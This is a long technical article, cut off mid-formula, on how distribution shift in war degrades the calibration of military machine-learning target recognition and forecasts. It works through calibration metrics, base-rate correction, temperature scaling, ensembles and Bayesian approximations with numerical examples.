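# Calibration of military machine-learning estimates under wartime distribution shift

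## What calibration means and what changes in war

Machine-learning models that recognize targets or forecast attacks usually attach a probability to each answer, such as a 90% chance that a vehicle is a missile launcher. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often its answers are right, so that about 90% of the vehicles it labels launchers at 90% are launchers. Developers can check calibration only on data they already have, which in peacetime come from test ranges, exercises and earlier wars. A new theater looks different from the places where those data were collected, and an enemy has reasons to change how his forces look.

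One US Air Force test shows how far a program's confidence can exceed its accuracy. In December 2021 Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, the service's assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, described a trial of an experimental target-recognition program. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program did well at first, when its sensor viewed the scene at a slant and it had to find only one surface-to-surface missile. When it then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost straight above, its accuracy was "maybe about 25 percent", but its stated confidence was 90%. Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm. Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) reported his remarks on December 13.

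Much about the test is not public. Simpson's account omits the number of images, the name and type of model, the accuracy before the change, and how confidence was measured. The 90% could be an average over all outputs or a round figure for a typical one. Sensor, angle and number of missiles all changed together, so an outsider can't tell which of them caused the poor result. Even a small sample could show a large gap between confidence and accuracy. If the program got 5 of 20 independent images right, its true accuracy could lie anywhere from roughly 9% to 49%, still far below 90%. Twenty frames from a single overflight would be much weaker evidence because they wouldn't be independent. The story has also changed in retelling. A 2026 Air Force Times article places the 25% "in real conditions", whereas Defense One describes a test. The result is good evidence that a very large gap can occur,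 but poor evidence of its usual size.

### Calibration, accuracy and ranking

Formally, a model is calibrated if, for every label y and every probability p it can output,

P(Y = y | stated probability of y is p) = p.

A model is calibrated if, among all the cases where it gives label y the probability p, a share p really are y. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to weather forecasting and reprints a table from 1920 that sorts 123 rain forecasts by their stated probability. Fifteen of them gave a 40 to 49% chance of rain, and it rained after eight of those, or 53%. Calibration describes a long run of cases, so a single "launcher, 90%" that proves to be a fuel truck is no evidence of a fault. A calibrated model is wrong in about one in ten of its 90% estimates.

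When there are more than two possible labels, calibration has more than one definition. Suppose a model gives a vehicle a 60% probability of being a launcher, 30% of being a fuel truck and 10% of being a bus. The weakest definition, which researchers test most often, covers only the confidence, meaning the probability of the chosen label (here 60%). The strictest requires all three probabilities to be right at once. Lane (2025), of the British defense company QinetiQ, notes in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* that the strict definition can matter when a less likely outcome would have severe consequences. This applies directly to targeting, where a commander may care more about the 10% for the bus than the 60% for the launcher.

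Calibration is also different from being right often and from ranking cases correctly. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (Prati and Johari, 2026) treats these as three separate qualities with separate measures. If every probability of "launcher" from a well-calibrated model is halved, the vehicles stay in the same order from most to least suspicious. An analyst who works down the list loses nothing, but every probability is now half what it should be. A model can also be well calibrated and unable to rank cases. If 5% of the vehicles in a sector are launchers, then 5% is the base rate, the probability that a vehicle is a launcher before anyone looks at it in particular. A program that assigns 5% to every vehicle, without using any camera data, is perfectly calibrated in that sector but can't help anyone decide which vehicle to look at.

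### Measuring the gap

Calibration is usually shown with a reliability diagram. An analyst sorts predictions into bins of similar confidence, then plots each bin's average confidence on the horizontal axis and its share of correct answers on the vertical axis. Perfectly calibrated predictions fall on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the diagram in one number. It is the average absolute difference between confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by each bin's share of the predictions.

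Suppose a detector makes 100 detections, 60 with confidence 0.9 and 40 with confidence 0.6.

| Confidence | Detections | Correct | Accuracy | Accuracy minus confidence | Weight | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 45 | 0.75 | −0.15 | 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 24 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

The ECE is 0.09. All of it comes from the detections on which someone is most likely to act, which can't be seen from the single number. Keeping the sign of each group's error gives the signed error, here −0.09, and in Lane's convention a negative value means overconfidence. Errors of opposite sign can cancel out in the signed error. If 33 of the 40 less certain detections had been correct, that group would have been underconfident by 0.225, the signed error would have been zero, and the ECE would have doubled to 0.18. If every output in Simpson's test really carried a confidence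 of 0.9, his figures would imply an ECE of 0.65.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between probability and outcome, with 1 for a correct detection and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better. For the detector above it is 0.222. Lane and Silva Filho and colleagues both describe how such a score breaks into parts: a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for separating cases with different outcomes, plus the uncertainty already in the data. For this detector the sum is 0.0135 − 0.0054 + 0.2139. The penalty outweighs the credit, so a lazy forecaster who gave every detection the overall success rate of 0.69 would do better, with a Brier score of 0.214 and an ECE of zero. Changing the 0.9s to 0.75 and leaving the 0.6s alone would bring the detector down to 0.2085 and put it back in front. (Brier's original formula adds up the errors over all labels and runs from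 0 to 2, while many later authors divide it, so scores from two papers may not be comparable.)

ECE has weaknesses that matter for military use. Bins with few cases give erratic values, and Lane reports that the same model's measured ECE tends to shrink as the test set grows. Rare events are a worse problem. If a model puts the chance of an attack at 0.1% and attacks come 1% of the time, it understates the risk tenfold, yet its ECE is only 0.009. Because each bin is an average, it can also hide opposite errors. Suppose a detector assigns 0.75 to a group of detections, half in open ground, where it is always right, and half under trees, where it is right half the time. The group looks perfectly calibrated, but a unit fighting in a forest would find only half of its detections correct.

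### Which military outputs carry probabilities

Target recognition is the most direct case. The Army Research Laboratory's *AI research strengthens certainty in battlefield decision-making* (2021) lists Aided Target Recognition, software that helps soldiers pick out targets in sensor data, among the uses for the laboratory's work on uncertainty. The laboratory said it wanted to teach neural networks when to say "I am sure" and to be right about it, which is close to a definition of calibration at high confidence. The announcement gives no calibration figures.

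Forecasts of conflict and attack are of the second kind. Researchers at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo run ViEWS, an early-warning system that publishes monthly forecasts, including the probability that fighting in a country will kill more than a set number of people. It is an academic project, but it addresses the sort of question a defense ministry asks, and each forecast can eventually be checked against the number of deaths recorded.

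Language models are the newest group. According to Air Force Times, the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, which fuses satellite, drone, radar and signals data, used Anthropic's Claude model to rank targets by strategic importance during the opening of the US-Iran war in 2026. Nobody can test a ranking's calibration unless it comes with probabilities. When language models do give probabilities, the ordinary tools apply. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), for example, scores their forecasts of real, mostly civilian events by ECE with ten bins. Establishing the outcomes is harder. *From Reliability to Fit*, published by the US Army War College, argues that calibration and similar checks help least when a system assesses enemy intent, because the truth may stay in dispute even afterwards. If a model gives a 70% chance that an enemy commander intends to withdraw, and he never gets the opportunity, there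 may be no outcome to record.

### What changes between training and use

Distribution shift is any difference between the data on which developers trained or calibrated a model and the data it receives in use. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, write it as a change in P(X, Y), the joint distribution of inputs X and labels Y. The effect on the model's probability estimates depends heavily on which part of that distribution changes.

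**Covariate shift** means that the inputs change while the relation between input and label, P(Y | X), stays the same. For example, a model trained on pictures of tanks in summer fields may be given pictures of tanks in snow. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) lists further causes, including blurred cameras, vibration from worn sensor mounts, and rain or fog heavier than the designers expected. The new sensor and angle in Simpson's test are also at least mostly covariate shift. Weather alone can sharply lower accuracy. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data that put Maven's accuracy at about 60% overall and under 30% in adverse conditions, but calibration can't be judged from these numbers without the matching confidence figures.

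**Label shift** means that the base rates change while each class looks the same as before. A third of the vehicles on a training range may be armored, compared with perhaps one in fifty on a supply road behind the front. A model that learned the range's proportions will tend to overestimate the probability that a vehicle on the road is armored.

**Concept shift** means that the same input comes to mean something else, as when civilian trucks start carrying weapons. Small Wars Journal (2025) describes a hypothetical Soviet-era T-72 tank used by coalition forces, which a model labels hostile with 89% confidence because every such tank in its training data belonged to the enemy. The same kind of error can occur without advanced technology. On February 28, 2026, a Tomahawk missile struck an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and UN and Iranian officials counted at least 168 dead. The building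 had stood inside a Revolutionary Guard compound until it was walled off between 2013 and 2016, and sources briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that the targeting coordinates came from intelligence that did not reflect the school's presence. Air Force Times reports that former officials blamed people and outdated data, not AI. But a classifier trained on the same old records would have learned the same wrong label, and nothing in those records would have lowered its confidence.

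**New classes** are things the model has no label for, such as a drone that first appears in the war's second year. Liu and colleagues treat this as an "open-set" form of label shift. An ordinary classifier must divide 100% probability among the labels it knows, so it will give the new drone one of those labels. In computer security, the equivalent is a new family of malware. *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* (Steier, Van Hegewald and colleagues, 2024), a RAND study for the US Air Force, examined how distribution shift affects malware recognition and the detection of network intrusions.

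These shifts rarely occur one at a time. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) tested calibration methods on civilian image collections, several of which combine a change of equipment with changes of population and base rates. A war can also add concept shift and new classes. A common safeguard is abstention, which means withholding a prediction, or passing the case to a person, when confidence is low. It would have done little in Simpson's test, because confidence was high.

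### Why data on an enemy's equipment are scarce

Armed forces can't solve this problem by training on the conditions of the coming war. When a self-driving car's model fails at some angle or in some light, its developers can go out and collect more pictures of pedestrians and streetlights. Defense One points out that Chinese and Russian surface-to-air missiles aren't on public view to be photographed in the same way. Most existing imagery comes from satellites and drones overhead, with very little from other viewpoints that nobody needed before. An enemy may also own only a few of the systems that matter most, hide them, and keep some radar settings in reserve for wartime, so that no peacetime recording contains those settings.

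Labels are also hard to get, because someone has to know what the object in each image really was. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of target recognition in synthetic aperture radar images, describes a shortage of labeled images and of target types, with common targets far outnumbering rare ones. This imbalance biases a classifier toward the common types. In *War Machine Learning* (2026), a doctoral dissertation covering several branches of military AI, Vasankari calls data, rather than algorithms, the primary constraint on the field.

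Developers increasingly fill gaps in their training data with synthetic images generated from real ones. These images can supply a missing angle on a known missile, but they help much less with a missile nobody has photographed, or with whatever camouflage a crew adds once war begins. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets at the front because they are camouflaged.

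The shortage also makes the model's probabilities harder to check. Developers adjust or bound these probabilities using a calibration set, which is labeled data held back from training, and this set has to resemble the cases the model will face. If they have no labeled pictures of a launcher from directly above, they cannot find out before the war whether the model's 90% estimates from that angle are right 90% of the time.

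## How a change in the data makes a probability wrong

A classifier's probability depends on how well an input fits each label and on how common each label was in the training data. War can change either one. The error is easiest to calculate under label shift, in which only the base rates change, because Bayes' rule (the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence) gives its exact size.

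### When only the base rate changes

Suppose a detector flags 90% of targets (its hit rate) and 5% of other vehicles (its false-alarm rate). Its developers test it on a range where half the vehicles are targets. An army then uses it on a road where one vehicle in a hundred is a target, and each kind of vehicle looks just as it did on the range.

| Per 10,000 vehicles | Range, 50% targets | Road, 1% targets |
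|---|---|---|
| Targets flagged | 4,500 | 90 |
| Other vehicles flagged | 250 | 495 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 94.7% | 15.4% |

The detector separates targets from other vehicles as well on the road as it did on the range. But the road has few targets to find and many other vehicles to mistake for them, so more than five in six alarms are false. With h for the hit rate, f for the false-alarm rate and π for the base rate,

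P(target | alarm) = hπ / [hπ + f(1 − π)].

A model trained where targets are rare tends to underestimate their probability when they become more common. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia classifier trained on X-rays of which 0.1% show the disease. In January it suddenly flags 5% of patients. Lipton and colleagues suspect that the true share is even higher, because the old base rate makes the model underestimate pneumonia in doubtful cases.

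Anyone who knows the new base rate can correct the probabilities without retraining the model. A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), so 94.7% is 18 to 1. The correction multiplies these odds by the ratio of the new prior odds to the old ones, where "prior odds" means the odds implied by the base rate:

new odds = old odds × [π_new / (1 − π_new)] ÷ [π_old / (1 − π_old)].

Here the prior odds fall from 1:1 to 1:99. Dividing the original odds of 18 by 99 gives new odds of 0.18, which is the 15.4% probability in the table. The version for any number of labels, derived by Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, multiplies each label's probability by the ratio of its new base rate to its old one, then rescales the results to add up to one. The derivation assumes that each class looks the same as before. *Aligning Evaluation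 with Clinical Priorities* (2025) makes the weaker assumption that the model's scores within each class keep the same distribution.

The correction magnifies small errors near certainty. It lowers a vehicle's probability of being a target from 99% on the range to 50% on the road, and from 99.9% to 91%. If a model outputs 99.9% where 99% would be right, its developers see an error of less than one percentage point on the range, but the army faces an error of 41 points on the road.

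Correcting for base rates can also make a model miss more members of rare classes. In a companion paper, Latinne, Saerens and Decaestecker classified land cover in a satellite image of 1.4 million pixels. They trained a simple model on 200 pixels from each of 11 classes, although the classes' true shares ran from 0.1% to 29.7%. The correction cut the overall error from 33.6% to 27.8%, but it raised the error on roads, which made up 0.7% of the image, from 32% to 76%, and the error on railways from 25% to 49%. When roads are that rare, a pixel that looks somewhat like a road is usually something else, so "road" is seldom the most probable label. Likewise, if a sector has many trucks and few missile launchers, an analyst who sees only the top label will miss most of the launchers. Showing the corrected probability lets the analyst decide whether a 15% chance of a launcher deserves a second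 look.

### Estimating the new base rate without labels

An army rarely knows the share of targets on a new road, but it can estimate it from the detector's own alarms. The detector flags a share s = hπ + f(1 − π) of all vehicles. Solving for the base rate gives

π = (s − f) / (h − f),

that is, the share flagged minus the false-alarm rate, divided by the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. On the road the detector flags 5.85% of vehicles, and (0.0585 − 0.05) / 0.85 gives 1%, as it should. Nobody has to label a single vehicle on the road.

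Lipton and colleagues extended this to many classes and proved that the estimate converges on the true base rates as data accumulate. Epidemiologists had used a similar estimator in 1966. The estimate converges even if the classifier is biased or badly calibrated, as long as three conditions hold. Each class must look the same as before, every class in the new data must also occur in the training data, and the classifier must respond differently to different classes. With two classes, the last condition means that the hit rate and the false-alarm rate must differ.

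Saerens and colleagues proposed an alternative that uses the probabilities themselves. It starts from the training base rates, corrects every case's probabilities, averages them to get a new estimate of the base rates, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. They tested both methods on artificial data with a neural network trained on equal numbers of two classes. When the true share of one class was 10%, the iterative method estimated 14.7% and the alarm-counting method 18.1%. Both estimates were too close to the training share of 50%, but correcting with the iterative one still raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, compared with 94.0% using the true share. According to *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), these two approaches still dominate the field, although the paper's own method did better than the iterative one on two standard collections of small images.

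None of these tests on artificial data used a base rate as low as 1%, where chance errors become serious. If the detector has processed 1,000 vehicles on the road, its estimate of the base rate has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, nearly as large as the base rate. The estimate will be negative more than one time in ten. Lipton and colleagues set negative values to zero, which makes every corrected target probability zero. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain. If developers measured it on 500 pictures of non-targets, its standard error is about one percentage point, even if conditions have not changed since.

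The correction also requires the old base rate. For an ordinary classifier, this is the class distribution of its training data, but a general language model used without task-specific training has no such distribution to look up. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) compared the base rates implicit in such models' outputs with the true ones. They nearly matched on one text dataset, but on another, matching them would have required moving 17 to 38 percentage points of probability between labels.

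### When two shifts coincide

If the false-alarm rate rises unnoticed from 5% to 6%, because of dust, a worn sensor or a few decoys, the detector flags 6.84% of vehicles, even though the base rate on the road is still 1%. The army, still using 5% in the formula, estimates the base rate as (0.0684 − 0.05) / 0.85, or 2.2%. It then adjusts the probability that a flagged vehicle is a target to 28%, when the correct figure is 13%.

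Most of this error comes from the estimated base rate. If the army had known the 1% base rate from ground patrols, the same outdated false-alarm rate would have given 15.4%, only about two points too high. The formula attributes all the extra alarms to extra targets, and when targets are rare, a few extra alarms are enough to double their estimated number. At a base rate of 50%, the same change in the false-alarm rate would have moved the estimate by less than one point.

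A fall in the false-alarm rate also makes the corrected probability wrong. If the rate falls to 4%, the detector flags 4.86% of vehicles, less than the 5% the army expects from false alarms alone. The estimated base rate is then negative, so the army sets it to zero. The corrected probability for a flagged vehicle is therefore also zero, although 18.5% of flagged vehicles are targets. If camouflage instead halves the hit rate to 45%, the corrected probability for a flagged vehicle is 7.8%, close to the true 8.3%, but the estimated number of targets on the road is less than half the real number.

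The alarm count alone can't reveal the mistake, because a base rate of 2.2% with 5% false alarms produces the same number of alarms as a base rate of 1% with 6%. The images contain more information than the count. Lipton and colleagues suggest reweighting the old labeled data to the estimated base rates and checking whether the result resembles the new images. A large mismatch means that more than the base rates has changed, but a small one is weaker evidence that nothing else has, since a one-point rise in false alarms may be hard to detect among thousands of varied images.

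Base rates can also change differently from place to place. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) covers this case, using the example of a disease whose frequency changes by age group while its symptoms at each age stay the same. Suppose half the vehicles in a sector are in forest, where 1.9% are targets, and half are in a town, where 0.1% are. The overall base rate is 1%, so the ordinary correction gives every alarm a 15.4% probability of being correct. The true probability is 26% in the forest and under 2% in the town, where a wrong strike is likely to kill the most civilians.

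In *RLSbench*, Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) tested methods that adapt a classifier to unlabeled new data. They trained more than 30,000 models on 560 pairs of old and new datasets in which base rates and appearance change together, including satellite images from different regions and years. Under severe changes in base rates, most of the popular methods did worse than no adaptation. Rebalancing the training data and then correcting for estimated base rates often improved accuracy by 2 to 10 points, even though the assumption behind the estimates was false. An imperfect correction can therefore be better than none when base rates have changed a lot, but it slightly hurt some methods when they had changed little. The study measured accuracy, but a correction can make the right label the most probable one and still leave its probability far off. Garg and colleagues also found that success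 depended on how the appearance of the classes had changed, which nobody can yet characterize in advance.

A better algorithm can't make up for the missing information. Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, proved for two classes that a perfect solution to any one of three tasks would solve the other two: calibrating a model on unlabeled data, estimating the share of targets in any unlabeled sample, and predicting the model's accuracy on that sample. The first two are linked because averaging calibrated probabilities gives the share of targets, and the share of targets among all vehicles with the same score is the calibrated probability for that score. An army that can't tell how many of its flagged vehicles are targets therefore can't be sure of its probabilities.

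### Why covariate shift harms real models

Covariate shift does not change P(Y | X), so a model that outputs the exact probability of "target" for every possible image would need no correction. Each image to which it gives 70% has a 70% chance of showing a target, so about 70% of those images will show one, whatever the mix of summer and winter scenes.

Real models are calibrated only on average, over the mix of inputs in the calibration set. The detector described earlier was always right on open ground and right half the time under trees. It looked calibrated at 0.75 only because the two terrains were equally common. If 90% of the new detections are under trees, the share that are right falls to 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 55%. P(Y | X) has not changed for any image. The model had never learned to distinguish the terrains, but this did not show while they were equally common. Where training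 data are sparse, a model may also be wrong about individual images, because many functions fit the training data equally well but disagree elsewhere.

Importance weighting can also correct this error. It gives each labeled example a weight equal to how common such inputs are in the new data divided by how common they were in the old. In the terrain example, detections under trees get a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and those in the open get 0.2, and the weighted accuracy on the old data is the correct 55%. Some forms of conformal prediction use the same weights. Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021), in *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*, point out that two importance-weighting methods for neural networks require access to the model's internal features to train a second classifier that distinguishes old images from new, and that developers have to compute new weights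 for every new kind and intensity of image corruption.

Weighting also needs calibration images of vehicles under trees and cannot help without them. If only 5 of 500 calibration images show such vehicles, those five will carry 90% of the total weight, and one mislabeled image among them can shift the result by 18 percentage points.

Target recognition is unlikely to involve pure covariate shift. Lipton and colleagues note that in recognition tasks the object causes the image, which makes label shift the more natural assumption. A blurred shape that could be a launcher or a fuel truck is more likely to be a launcher where launchers are common, so P(Y | X) changes with the base rate. A new theater usually changes both the terrain and the base rates, and then neither covariate shift nor label shift alone describes the change.

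### Confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a very common type of network becomes more confident as its inputs move very far from the training data. These networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive numbers through unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region the score for every label is a linear function of the input.

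In the proof, an input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers. Because there are finitely many regions and each is convex, the input eventually enters a last region and stays there. In that region the labels' scores grow in straight lines with different slopes, so the top label's lead grows without limit. The network turns scores into probabilities with an exponential function. With two labels, a lead of 2 gives 88% confidence, 5 gives 99.3%, and 10 gives 99.995%. Temperature scaling, which divides all scores by one fitted number, only postpones the effect, since the divided lead still grows without limit. The theorem holds for almost every direction, provided that no two labels have identical slopes in a region. Hein and colleagues also proved that an older design, the radial basis function network, approaches equal probabilities for all labels far from its data, so not all classifiers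 are overconfident there.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to ordinary images, because pixel values have a maximum and can't be multiplied indefinitely. The paper's experiments gave more mixed results. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, had an average confidence of 95% on its own test images and 80% on photographs of house numbers. Since none of its labels was right for a house number, 80% was still far too high. On noise that the researchers had optimized to fool the network, its confidence was close to 100%. They also trained a network to give every label equal probability when shown such noise. Its confidence on house numbers dropped to 26%, but on CIFAR-100, a collection of similar pictures of other things, it stayed at 76%. The CIFAR-100 result is less encouraging for military use, because a new armored vehicle resembles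 the old ones much more than it resembles noise.

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports a gentler pattern across eight image and text datasets, in which predictions tended to drift toward a constant as inputs moved away from the training data. For a classifier, this constant is close to the frequency of each class in the training data. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals inside the network, so the output depended mostly on the fixed terms that each layer adds. The pattern had exceptions, including inputs designed to deceive the network, and Kang and colleagues could not specify when to rely on it.

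The two results are compatible, because Hein and colleagues describe what happens when someone scales an input without limit, while Kang and colleagues describe typical behavior under blur, noise, rotation and changes of style. Even the behavior Kang and colleagues describe doesn't ensure calibration, because accuracy can fall faster than confidence and because the predictions drift toward the base rates in the training data. A network trained on the range described above would give an unrecognizable vehicle on the road about a 50% chance of being a target, when the base rate there is 1%.

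A network's default prediction on unfamiliar inputs depends on how its developers train it. Kang and colleagues trained some networks to predict rewards instead of labels, with +1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, a blind guess earns −3.5 on average, so a network whose predictions move toward that average will abstain more often. These networks did abstain more often as images became less like the training images, while ordinary classifiers almost never abstained.

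### Concept shift and new classes

The repairs described so far change how much each old example counts, which can't help when objects that look the same now have different labels. If a training set contains 1,000 civilian trucks and none is armed, the weighted share of armed trucks is zero under any choice of weights. Unlabeled pictures from the new theater don't help either. If militias hide weapons under the tarpaulins, the trucks look the same as before, so the model's inputs and outputs have the same distribution as in peacetime, and no test on them can detect a difference. Only new labels can reveal the change, and somebody has to get those by inspecting trucks, watching them fire or learning about them from another source.

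New classes cause a similar failure, because an ordinary classifier has to choose among the labels it knows. Its accuracy on a vehicle of a new class is zero, but its confidence in the label it chooses can't fall below one divided by the number of labels, which is 50% with two labels and 10% with ten. Correcting for base rates doesn't add the missing label. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* observes that the iterative method only rescales probabilities, so a label at zero stays at zero.

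The unknown vehicles also distort the estimates for known ones. Suppose 2% of the vehicles on the road are a new civilian model that the detector flags half the time, 1% are targets, and the detector's error rates for all other vehicles are unchanged. The detector then flags 6.75% of all vehicles, from which the army estimates that 2.1% of vehicles are targets. It adjusts the probability that a flagged vehicle is a target to 27%, when the true figure is 13%. An unnoticed rise in false alarms produces nearly the same error, and the army can't tell from the alarm count which of the two has happened.

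Some methods allow for an unseen class. Garg and colleagues cite work that extends label shift to such cases by assuming that the known classes still look as they did. A method can then treat whatever the known classes fail to explain as new. The assumption fails if the enemy repaints his old vehicles in the same month that he introduces a new one. Even a correct estimate that 2% of vehicles are of an unknown type doesn't show whether they are launchers or ambulances.

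## Recalibration, ensembles and Bayesian methods

Developers can adjust a finished model's probabilities to match its record on a calibration set, or average the predictions of several versions of the model so that confidence falls where the versions disagree. Adjustment takes almost no computation and works very well until the data change. Averaging usually takes more computation and stays better calibrated when the data change, but researchers have measured large errors with both methods when the change was severe.

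### Temperature scaling and isotonic regression

A classifier computes a raw score for each label. It then turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. With two labels, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores. If "launcher" scores 4 higher than "truck", the probability of "launcher" is 1 / (1 + e⁻⁴), or 98%.

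Temperature scaling divides every score by one number, the temperature T, before the softmax function converts the scores to probabilities. Suppose there are two labels and one leads by 4, which gives it a probability of 98%. With T = 2, the lead shrinks to 2 and the probability to 88%. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence and one below 1 raises it. Scaling doesn't change which label scores highest, so accuracy stays the same.

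Developers choose the temperature T that minimizes the average of −log(p) on a calibration set, where p is the probability the model gave to the true label. If the top label leads by 4 on each of 1,000 calibration images and is right on 880 of them, the best temperature is 2, because it lowers the model's confidence from 98% to 88%, which matches its accuracy. Real calibration sets contain many different leads, so a single temperature can leave the model overconfident at some levels and underconfident at others.

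Isotonic regression corrects confidences with a step function instead of a single temperature. Developers sort the calibration cases by confidence, then find the function that comes closest to the actual outcomes without ever decreasing. Suppose four equal groups of detections have confidences of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, and accuracies of 50%, 70%, 64% and 80%. The third group has higher confidence than the second but lower accuracy, so the method merges the two and gives both their average accuracy, 67%. The corrected probabilities are 50%, 67%, 67% and 80%. This can correct errors that differ between confidence levels, but it needs more labeled data than fitting a single temperature because each step is based on only part of the calibration set.

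### Why an old correction may not fit new data

A temperature fitted on old data does not account for changes in new data. Suppose that in a new theater the top label still leads by 4 but is right only 60% of the time. The correct temperature would be about 10, but the old one is still 2, so the model still outputs 88%. Salvador and colleagues formalize this as temperature scaling's assumption that probabilities calibrated for the old distribution also hold for the new one.

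The old temperature can still help if it happens to move confidence in the right direction. Networks that are overconfident on familiar images tend to be more overconfident on unfamiliar ones, so the old temperature correctly lowers their confidence, but usually by too little. If a network was underconfident on the old images, its fitted temperature is below 1 and raises confidence on the new images, where it probably should fall.

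*Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) tested temperature scaling in a situation much like meeting a new variant of a known tank. Networks learned broad classes from some subtypes and were then tested on others. On one dataset, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 0.025 to 0.014 on familiar subtypes, but only from 0.217 to 0.178 on unfamiliar ones. Across four datasets, it reduced the ECE on unfamiliar subtypes by 18% to 57%, but never closed the gap with familiar ones. Vector scaling, a more flexible correction, transferred worst to unfamiliar subtypes even though it fitted the familiar ones best. On one dataset, its ECE on unfamiliar subtypes was 0.253, compared with 0.196 for temperature scaling. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of satellite-image models, found that temperature scaling left the calibration error under cloud almost unchanged.

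To recalibrate a model for new, unlabeled images, Salvador and colleagues pixelated or otherwise corrupted labeled calibration images at several intensities and fitted a temperature to each corrupted set. They then computed the model's average confidence on the new images and used the temperature from the corrupted set with the closest average. This beat comparable methods on several kinds of shift, but it works only if sets with similar average confidence also have similar accuracy. In the Air Force test that Simpson described, confidence was 90% while accuracy was about 25%. The method would probably have matched those images with a set on which the program was accurate, and left the confidence unchanged.

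### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. It outputs the unweighted average of the networks' probabilities.

Averages can hide very different situations. Suppose three networks look at two photographs. On the first, a blurred one, each gives "launcher" a probability of 65%. On the second they give 95%, 90% and 10%. The average is 65% both times, but in the second case the networks contradict one another. The usual measure of this disagreement is

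H(average prediction) − average of H(each member's prediction),

where H is entropy, which for two labels runs from 0 bits at certainty to 1 bit at 50/50. The first photograph gives 0.93 − 0.93 = 0 bits of disagreement, and the second gives 0.93 − 0.41, or about 0.53. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, a survey of the field, explain the usual reading. The members' own average entropy reflects ambiguity in the image, and the remainder reflects what the model has failed to learn, which more data could reduce. They caution that the split is a convention and depends on the kind of model and the inputs it receives.

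Disagreement among an ensemble's members can indicate that they lack knowledge about an image, because training forces them to agree only on images like those in the training data. On other images, their answers depend partly on their random starting weights. Gillis and Trappenberg attribute the success of ensembles to the way networks with different starting weights settle into distinct solutions, while many methods that need less computation explore only the area around one solution.

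The members still share their training data, and with it many of their errors. In the earlier example of the coalition T-72, five networks trained on the same pictures would all label the tank hostile. Agreement shows that the training data pointed clearly to one answer, which may be wrong. Even random errors overlap. If each member's error has variance v and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average of M members has an error variance of

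v × [1/M + (1 − 1/M)ρ].

Averaging five ensemble members with independent errors cuts the variance to a fifth of a single member's. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the variance falls by only 16%, and adding more members cannot cut it by more than 20%. One way to try to reduce the correlation is to train each member on a different portion of the data. *Lost in the Folds* (2026) compared such ensembles with ordinary deep ensembles on medical images. The ordinary ones were better calibrated on familiar data, and neither kind was consistently better after a shift.

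### Cheaper ways to average

Bayesian methods begin from the observation that many settings of a network's weights fit the training data about equally well. Instead of relying on one setting w, they average the predictions of all of them, weighted by how plausible each is given the data D:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw.

Nobody can compute this integral for a large network, so researchers approximate it. Some regard a deep ensemble as one such approximation that uses a few good settings instead of all of them.

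**Monte Carlo dropout** needs only one network. Dropout switches off a random fraction of the network's units at each training step. Developers normally stop using it after training, but in Monte Carlo dropout they keep it on, run the same image through the network perhaps 30 times with different units switched off, and average the outputs. The resulting versions of the network share almost all their weights, so they resemble one another more than separately trained networks do. Gillis and Trappenberg report that the method tends to understate ignorance, particularly far from the training data. The spread of the outputs also depends on the dropout rate, which developers often set for other reasons.

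**The Laplace approximation** starts from a network that developers have already trained and asks how far each weight could move before the fit got noticeably worse. If the training loss curves steeply around a weight's value, the data have pinned that weight down. If the loss is flat, the data say little about it. The method represents the plausible weights by a bell curve centered on the trained values, with covariance

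(C + λI)⁻¹,

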